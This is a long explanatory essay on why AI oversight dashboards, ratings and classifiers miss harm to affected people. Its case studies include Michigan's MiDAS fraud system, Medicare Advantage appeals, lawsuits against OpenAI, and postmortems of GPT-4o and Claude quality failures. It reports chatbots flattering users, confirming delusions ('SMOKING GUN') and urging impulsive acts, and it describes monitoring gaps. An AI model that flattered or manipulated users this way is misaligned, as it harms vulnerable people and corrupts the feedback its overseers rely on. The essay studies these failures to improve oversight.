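# Detecting when AI oversight dashboards diverge from what affected people experience

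## What an oversight dashboard records

An oversight dashboard is the metrics, alerts and summaries an organisation uses to monitor an AI system that people already use or that already makes decisions about them. The organisation may be a company with a chatbot, a hospital whose doctors use a program to write up their appointments, or a bank that scores loan applications. Its staff cannot read every conversation or revisit every decision, so they act on what software counts for them. Some harms are never counted, and staff misread or ignore others that are, so the numbers can improve while the people affected by the system fare worse.

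A chatbot is harder to monitor than a payroll system, partly because it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on the problem in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on these workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people and the system interact, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on human flourishing. Uptime is easier to measure than flourishing, and workshop participants named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data already exist, as one of the main hazards.

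### Where the numbers come from

The simplest source of data is the call log. When an application sends a prompt to a language model (a program that generates text in reply), monitoring software can record the call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common format from an open-source project, lists the fields: the model's name, the provider, a conversation identifier if there is one, the number of tokens (word fragments) in the input and output, the reason the model stopped generating, and an error type if the call failed. By default, software that follows the convention leaves out the prompt and reply because they take up space and often contain personal information. An operator can choose to include them in the log or keep them in a separate store with more restricted access.

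Usage, latency and error rates come from these records. Latency is waiting time, and OpenTelemetry has standard measures of it for the whole operation and for the wait until the first token. An error here means something like a timeout or a server fault, so if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine within two seconds, the log records a fast, successful call. Logs can also be scattered across distributed infrastructure, as participants in the NIST workshops described. A company that develops a model often cannot tell how people use it inside another firm's product unless that firm shares that information.

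Users rate responses, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes how these ratings fit with its other checks. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test it on prepared tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and employees chat with it to form an impression. The company then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new model and OpenAI compares their thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use with those of users on another version. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but as of May 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination (invented facts) and deception more to track progress than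 to stop a release.

Ratings depend on which users choose to give them. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. Classifiers, which are programs that assign text to categories such as harassment or requests for explicit content, avoid this problem because they don't need users to respond. An operator can run them on every stored conversation. Automated graders assess quality in a similar way, and OpenTelemetry provides fields for their scores and for labels such as "pass" or "not relevant".

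A dashboard's counts of complaints and appeals leave out affected people who never file one. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026 in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 11% of appeals succeeded, but these figures don't show how many of the bans were mistakes. Applying 11% to all the bans gives about 1.2 million, which is probably far too high because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Using 42,000 as the total assumes that everyone wrongly banned appealed and won.

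### From event to decision

All of these numbers arrive late in a sequence that has four stages:

1. An event happens to someone.
2. A person or a program makes a record.
3. Records become a metric.
4. The metric prompts a decision.

This case is invented, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found real conversations much like it on Claude.ai. A woman pastes a curt message from her brother into a chatbot and asks how to reply. The chatbot calls the brother toxic and drafts a message cutting off contact, which she sends word for word. He stops answering her calls, and within a week she regrets sending it.

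The system records little of this conversation. The call log holds a model name, a few hundred tokens and no error. An operator that stores text also has the exchange up to when the user closed the window. She pressed thumbs-up because that evening the draft put her anger into words. In the metrics, her conversation adds one to the week's usage and one to the favourable ratings, and a classifier for threats or self-harm gives it a low score. On Monday a product manager looks at a chart of accurate numbers, sees that the satisfaction figure has risen since the new model version went out, and decides to keep the version.

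If she had come back and written that she wished she had never sent the message, the transcript would have recorded the harm, and a classifier for expressions of regret might have counted it. The manager could still have decided the count was too small to act on.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the later part of this sequence as a control loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch what the intervention changed. Overseers work from cues such as logs, alerts and performance summaries, and they do worse when the cues are hidden, arrive late or are spread across several systems. The paper also distinguishes between having a cue, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The four-stage chain starts earlier than this loop, with the event itself, because overseers can't notice a cue that nobody recorded.

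The brother never used the chatbot, but he is still one of the affected people, meaning everyone the system has an effect on, whether or not they use it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) define the group about as broadly. For ChatGPT it can include users' loved ones, for a tool that writes medical notes it includes patients as well as staff, and for a lending algorithm it means the loan applicants. The overlap between users and affected people varies considerably by system. A chatbot's users are often the people it harms, but the user of a lending algorithm is a bank employee, and an applicant the bank turns down has no feedback button to press.

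### Proxy metrics, exposure and capture rate

A proxy metric is a number that stands in for something harder to measure, as thumbs-up ratings stand in for benefit to the user. Organisations rely on proxies because they often can't measure the real quantity. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that correct answers for checking a live system tend to be late, expensive or nonexistent.

Sharma and colleagues tested the thumbs-up proxy on conversations that Claude users had rated. They used a language model to identify conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, or to take over the user's moral judgements or personal decisions. These conversations received thumbs-up at a higher rate than average. When the transcripts showed signs that harm had already happened, the rate was still above average among users who had adopted a false belief, but well below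 average among those who had acted on the chatbot's words, often with regret. On this evidence, a thumbs-down depends heavily on whether the user has noticed the harm. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there was. Ten complaints from a thousand conversations are more worrying than ten from a million. When exposure is high, even a low rate can mean many cases. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as they assume, that is about 76,000 such conversations daily.

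The choice of exposure also matters because an overall rate depends on the mix of conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. If more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even though nothing had improved for other users.

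Capture rate is the share of harms that occurred which a given monitoring or reporting channel recorded: if a system harms 200 people and the complaints desk hears from ten of them, the desk's capture rate is 5%. The quantities fit together in a simple product:

recorded harms = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × capture rate

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month, harms someone in one of every thousand, and has a complaints channel with a capture rate of 5%. The dashboard records 50 complaints. If traffic doubles and the company moves the complaint form to a page that is harder to find, halving the capture rate to 2.5%, the dashboard still records 50 complaints, although the number of people harmed has risen from 1,000 to 2,000. A company normally knows its exposure (here, the number of conversations) and its recorded harms, but it has to estimate the harm rate and the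 capture rate. Dividing recorded harms by exposure gives only the product of those two rates.

### Summarising conversations in bulk

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to find patterns across very many Claude conversations without employees reading them. A language model first extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic. Software then converts the topic descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and groups nearby ones into clusters. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for an analyst to browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about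 $49.

This method's main advantage over a classifier is that nobody has to specify a harm in advance. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also flagged harmless requests for help with a CV. The two percentages only loosely measure the share of concerning conversations that the classifiers caught, because another model's rating on a five-point scale determined what counted as concerning, and Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

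Clio can miss rare harms. To protect privacy, it ordinarily discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off, which could exclude a harm that affected thirty people. Anthropic removes the threshold in safety investigations, where authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues advise against relying on Clio to detect rare behaviour, because it works by finding similarities among many conversations. Clio also excludes some customers, including certain organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

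A year later, researchers were using the same method to measure particular harms as well as to list topics. The Sharma study covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Before clustering, a small model screened out irrelevant conversations, mostly technical work, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The larger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

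### What a conversation log leaves out

Tools of this kind can cover nearly every stored conversation, but nothing that happens outside those conversations. Tamkin and colleagues list among Clio's fundamental limitations that it analyses what people type, not what they go on to do. In the invented case, a log could contain the draft and perhaps the woman's thanks, but not the brother's reaction or what she would have written without the chatbot.

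Sharma and colleagues found signs of completed harm. A user had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted in a way that appeared to go against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers regard both figures as probable lower bounds, because a person who follows advice and later regrets it has no particular reason to tell the chatbot. Most users who had taken on distorted beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them. The study also treated each conversation in isolation, so it could not follow one person from week to week. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so to study the trend from late 2024 to late 2025 the researchers had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate, which may differ from the rest.

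Further analysis of a dashboard's logs can correct a badly chosen metric or a weak classifier, but it cannot recover an event that left no trace in them. The organisation may also have no record of the people best placed to describe such an event. The information has to come from outside the logs, from sources such as an affected person who reports the event, an employee who saw it happen, or an investigator who asks a sample of people.

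## How harm goes missing between the event and the metric

Information about harm can be lost at any step between an event and a decision. The event may leave no record, or the record may count a harmful exchange as a success. When an analyst turns records into a metric, they may count people who said nothing as satisfied, or use an average that hides the bad treatment of a minority. An organisation can also fail to act on an accurate warning.

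### No record of the harm

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), an automated system that did not use machine learning, to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, MiDAS issued fraud findings that no employee checked, some on claims dating back to 2007. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, the agency later acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people in this way.

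The users of MiDAS were agency staff, not the people it accused. A count of fraud cases does not distinguish false findings from true ones. That count reached 53,633 by mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The consequences came later and elsewhere. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and some of the accused faced criminal charges.

Claimants began to expose the errors by appealing. In April 2014 an administrative law judge, Winston Wheaton, ruled that one finding of fraud came from "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". MiDAS kept issuing findings unchecked for another fifteen months. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported from a state audit that more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge by April 2015. Someone who represented claimants told the station that people took time off work for a fraud hearing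 and learned on arrival that the case was over. Claimants filed a class action in 2015, and FOX 17 ran a series of reports on people the agency had wrongly fined. That autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

State auditors reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In December the state published its own review, which found an error rate of 93%. The Associated Press (2017) explained that this rate covers only the findings that MiDAS, the automated system, made alone, not all 53,633 cases. The agency reviewed about 28,000 more cases in which employees had some part, and found a lower but still significant error rate. Bridge Michigan reported that the state agreed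 to sweeping reforms in 2017.

Appeal judges' rulings had therefore contained evidence of the errors since at least the spring of 2014, but a count of fraud findings could not show it. The appeals record was also incomplete. The auditors found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, who then could not appeal in time. Television reports covered some of the people missing from the record, though news coverage has its own biases.

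Harm to a chatbot's user can also go unrecorded if it happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who had acted on false beliefs. Some had ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they took for conspirators, and the researchers knew this only because those users mentioned it in the same conversation.

### Harmful exchanges that people rate well

Even when a record exists, it can mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to potentially harmful conversations, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The pattern held across subject areas, so people rating chats about relationships higher than chats about code can't explain it.

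The content of the conversations helps explain the ratings. When Claude risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it did so far more often by agreeing too eagerly with something the user already believed than by inventing facts. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched and followed, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another set of conversations, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Most of these users had asked for the agreement or the message they received, so they had an obvious reason to press thumbs-up.

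Some of those thumbs-up ratings may be deserved, since the researchers graded the potential for harm and accept that people can reasonably defer to advice. But those reasons don't justify the thumbs-up ratings from users who had adopted a false belief.

Rated conversations are also a poor guide to change over time. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talked about doesn't fully explain the increase. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to the model, because the people giving ratings may have changed too. For instance, as models make fewer plain mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback.

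A misleading rating does more damage if a company also trains on it, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data for the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. A common training method uses a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people would prefer and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would steer Claude away from replies that support disempowerment, such as giving a moral verdict when a user asks for one.

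The researchers used a language model to write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to provoke disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring answer from progressively larger sets. If the preference model penalised disempowering replies, they should have become rarer as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed. The preference model neither noticeably worsened nor corrected the problem on these deliberately provocative prompts.

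### Silence read as satisfaction

Most people who receive an unwelcome decision never formally object, and an organisation can easily mistake their silence for consent. This is unusually easy to see in US health insurance, because the government requires insurers to report what happens when people do object. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Its insurers require prior authorisation, or approval in advance, for some kinds of care. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the published figures don't separate denials made by software from those made by a person.

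*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the newest figures, for 2025. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. But insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one with a reversal rate of 0% may have turned down every appeal or received none.

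The 2024 data do include the number of appeals, and they cover all Medicare Advantage insurers. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. The lower reversal rate for 2025 isn't evidence of a downward trend, because the 2025 data leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

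These numbers don't establish how many denials were wrong. An insurance executive can't take reassurance from the fact that nearly nine in ten went unchallenged, and a critic can't apply the 80.7% to every denial to conclude that insurers wrongly refused more than three million requests.

An invented example shows how little the appeals settle. An insurer denies 10,000 requests. Patients appeal 1,000 of the denials and win 800. If all 9,000 unchallenged denials were correct, 800 of the 10,000 were wrong, which is 8%. If all 9,000 were mistakes, the total is 9,800, or 98%. Now suppose that 40% of the unchallenged denials were wrong. That adds 3,600 mistakes to the 800, for a total of 4,400, or 44%. The general formula is:

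share wrong = (share appealed × share of appeals won) + (share not appealed × error rate among those not appealed)

Appeals data supply every term needed to calculate the overall error rate for denials except the error rate among those nobody appealed, which reviewers can estimate only by examining those cases. With KFF's figures for 2024, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%.

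Even that range assumes that every reversed denial was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the right documents. In that case, the insurer had grounds to refuse it at the time, but the patient still waited longer for care.

As with Anthropic's account bans, the success rate of appeals may be far from the error rate among people who don't appeal. In Michigan the two happened to be close: claimants overturned 92% of the fraud findings they appealed, and the state's review found that 93% of the findings made without human involvement were wrong. But the two figures cover different sets of cases, and errors were so common that almost any sample would have revealed them.

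The share of decisions that people appeal also varies widely. In 2024 patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 19.9% of those by CVS Health. Kaiser's patients may have had fewer reasons to appeal or found it harder to do so. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, so its low appeal rate doesn't show that its decisions were sound. An organisation can also cause people not to appeal by failing to notify them properly, as Michigan's agency did.

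### Averages that hide a small group

An average can improve while some of the people in it fare much worse. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. A chatbot with the same proportion might have 80% user approval both in these conversations and in the rest. If a new version cut approval to zero in these conversations but raised it to 81% in the rest, overall approval would rise to 80.7%, and the new version would score higher in an A/B test.

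Splitting the result by group would reveal the collapse if the company can identify the group and has enough conversations from it. If the test included 30,000 rated conversations, about 100 would involve severely vulnerable users. A drop to zero would be obvious, but a drop from 80% to 75% would be hard to distinguish from chance, which can easily move a rate based on 100 conversations by eight points in either direction.

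KFF's insurance data have the same weakness. The average denial rate of 7.7% for 2024 includes rates of 4.2% at Elevance Health and 12.8% at UnitedHealth Group, and each company's rate is itself an average. The federal agency that runs Medicare didn't collect the figures by type of service, so they can't show whether insurers refused nursing-home stays far more often than scans. The agency began a pilot in 2026 to collect that detail and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

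A breakdown can also mislead if it uses the wrong measure of exposure. UnitedHealth's denial rate was about three times Elevance's, but it received one request per member, compared with three at Elevance. That works out to about 13 denials per 100 members at both companies. Someone choosing a plan might care more about that number than about the denial rate, and neither number measures how many denials were wrong.

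### A warning that nobody acts on

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their allegations concern harm that did reach the company's records. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, they allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of the messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the family, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have done so and already blocked requests for copyrighted text.

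If these figures are right, much of the evidence of harm was lost after the software had recorded it. Each message had its own score, and a weekly count for this one user would have risen steeply. The family also says OpenAI had software that could look for patterns across whole conversations and would have revealed the danger if the company had applied it to Adam's. Single scores could also be badly wrong. The family says the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

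OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company's lawyers told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. The family's lawyer called the court filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

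OpenAI and the Raines disagree partly about what counts as acting on a warning. OpenAI points to ChatGPT's replies inside the chat, while the Raines argue that the company could also have ended conversations or sent them to human reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the month the family sued, staff reviewed conversations when software detected a user planning to harm others, and could report an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. It also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated severity and that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

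The Raines' suit was an early one among many. By February 2026 a California court had grouped a number of mental-health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October.

British Columbia's suit against OpenAI concerns a warning that employees read. In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead two family members at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's safety team had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company did not alert the police. The province alleges that members of the team recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary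 of Guardian reporting, the province bases that claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, and no court has yet tested the claim that OpenAI's leaders overruled the team.

A company has some reason to hold back. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If software wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, reviewers would face 90,000 false alarms a week, and a police visit to a harmless person in distress can itself do damage. Those numbers are a reason to set the alert threshold carefully, but they matter much less once trained staff have read the conversations and recommended a call, as the province says happened here.

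### What better metrics can mend

One objection is that all of these failures come from bad measurement and better metrics would fix them, and there is evidence for this. In 2026 OpenAI reported on safety summaries, notes that help ChatGPT keep track of signs of risk that become clear only over time. In the company's tests, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These tests don't measure how many people the summaries protected, but the summaries do address the problem of scattered signals that the Raines describe.

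Michigan already had the information it needed to chart the share of fraud findings upheld on appeal each month. Such a chart would probably have exposed the problems with MiDAS long before August 2015. How much a new metric helps depends on the stage at which the harm went unrecorded.

| Where harm drops out | What a new metric can do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Add outcomes from elsewhere, such as appeal rulings | Harm to people who never reach an appeal body |
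| Good ratings for harmful exchanges | Grade the transcripts, or ask users again later | False beliefs that users still hold |
| Silence | Very little, if it uses appeals alone | The error rate among people who did not appeal |
| Averages | Split the figures by group | Groups that are very small or that nobody has identified |
| Warnings without action | Combine scattered warnings and count the unanswered ones | Whether someone with authority will act |

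Averages are the easiest to fix, since the company often has the data and only needs to break them down differently. Misleading ratings are harder to fix. A company could ask users a month later whether they regretted following the chatbot's advice, and the woman who sent the message to her brother would probably say yes. But most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues identified as having acted on a distorted belief still held it, so they would give another thumbs-up. Finding those cases takes a judge other than the user, such as a relative, a clinician or a program that grades transcripts.

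To find harm that went unreported or unrecorded, someone has to examine unchallenged denials or contact people who never used the system, and the resulting metric will be only as good as that work. An organisation may be reluctant to do it, because the first accurate count is likely to make its performance look worse.

Measuring harm also doesn't determine who must respond to a warning. OpenAI has arranged for some warnings to reach people outside the company. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety notifications, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced a similar feature that will let adults name a trusted contact. A more accurate classifier makes these alerts more useful, but it would have made no difference in the Tumbler Ridge case as British Columbia describes it, because the safety staff had already recognised the danger and lacked the authority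 to call the police.

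## Three AI product failures that users noticed and tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite doubts from some of its testers. It withdrew the update within days and published a postmortem explaining what went wrong and why nobody stopped it. Anthropic has published two postmortems about drops in Claude's quality. In all three cases, users complained about problems that the company's tests had missed or had shown to be minor.

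Companies write postmortems only about faults they eventually found, so these cases can't show how often complaining users are right. The postmortems do give dates and percentages that outsiders seldom see. Journalists who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees have also published a second account of the OpenAI case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised people extravagantly, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

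The offline evaluations of a new version of ChatGPT generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how engineers narrowed many candidate versions to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure inside the company.

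The staff who chat with each new model before launch were less happy, and the two accounts differ on what they said. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

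Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The remedy depends on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. If they felt only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly needed a test for sycophancy, which Anthropic had developed in 2022 but OpenAI's launch process lacked. If they had named the problem, OpenAI needed someone willing to delay a launch based on their judgment.

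The A/B test was a poor check on the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then compared versions partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well at both. Adding more users to the test would only have measured their approval more precisely. Siding with the test was still understandable, because a few experts can dislike a change that millions of users would welcome, and an A/B test helps guard against that. But the expert testers' judgement didn't depend on thumbs ratings, so their disagreement deserved more weight than their small number suggests.

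Users started complaining as soon as the update was out. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

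OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and hallucination, as grounds for stopping a launch, and to act on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice much difference.

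### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the company's problems that summer to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models.

From 5 August, routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a system spreads requests over its servers, and unintentionally misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could get worse answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

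The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Now and then Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

The third was the hardest to pin down. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate routine to pick out the most probable ones. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this routine return completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for another symptom hid the fault until late August, when they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one attempt and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

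Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding model that writes a faulty line and then fixes it can still pass a test that checks only the finished program, even though the user had to wait for the fix.

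Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic*. Anthropic limits engineers' access to user conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. Loosening those limits would expose the private conversations of people who had no complaint. A thumbs-down can therefore give an engineer a conversation to read, as well as adding to a count.

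Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic reversed the wrong TPU setting on 2 September and began correcting the routing on 4 September. That day it also undid the compiler-related change for its Haiku 3.5 model. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' reports about that model fitted the same bug. In a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said detailed community reports had helped to isolate the faults.

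The company has since written evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service, where a routing error would show up. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes one critic, the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a single piece of code. Hearn has a point about the compiler bug, since a unit test could compare the fast routine's answer with the correct one, but it wouldn't catch a request going to the wrong server.

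### Why early complaints look like noise

Anthropic says it could not at first tell the August reports from the normal variation in user feedback. An invented example shows how this can happen even when people complain readily. Suppose that 1% of normal replies draw a complaint, because the user was in a hurry or the question was too hard, and that 20% of degraded replies do. Then:

complaint rate = (share of normal replies × 1%) + (share of degraded replies × 20%)

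The rate is 1.00% with no fault and 1.15% if 0.8% of replies are degraded. If 16% are degraded, it reaches 4.04%, a rise that would be easy to notice.

On a product with 10,000 replies a day, the smaller fault raises daily complaints from 100 to about 115. Chance alone moves a count of 100 by ten or more on roughly a third of days. On a product with a million replies a day, complaints would rise from 10,000 to about 11,500, which is far too large an increase to be chance. But the normal complaint rate also varies, and a price rise or a popular post about bad answers can push it up. If the rate is usually between 0.8% and 1.2%, then 1.15% is ordinary, however many people use the product.

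Reading complaints helps less when degradation is low. At 0.8% degradation, only about one complaint in seven comes from the fault, and the rest concern the product's usual failings. At 16%, about four in five come from the fault.

On the smaller product, the 80 misrouted replies a day draw 16 complaints, where 80 normal replies would draw about one. An engineer who knew which server produced each reply could sort complaints by server and see the difference within a day, while the overall rate still looked healthy. Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect the online reports with its recent changes, and a post that Claude "feels dumber" doesn't identify the server responsible. The 1% and 20% complaint rates are made up, and the postmortem gives no actual rates, so the real signal may have been stronger or weaker.

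### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, Anthropic was again investigating complaints that it could not at first distinguish from normal variation. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and the models had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes.

Anthropic's internal tests partly caught the first failure. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. The tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company added notices explaining how to change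 the setting, but most people kept the default. A manager looking only at usage data might have concluded that they were satisfied. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April and said the change had been the wrong trade-off.

The second cause was a bug. On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete Claude's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, which saves time and money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the same bug explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

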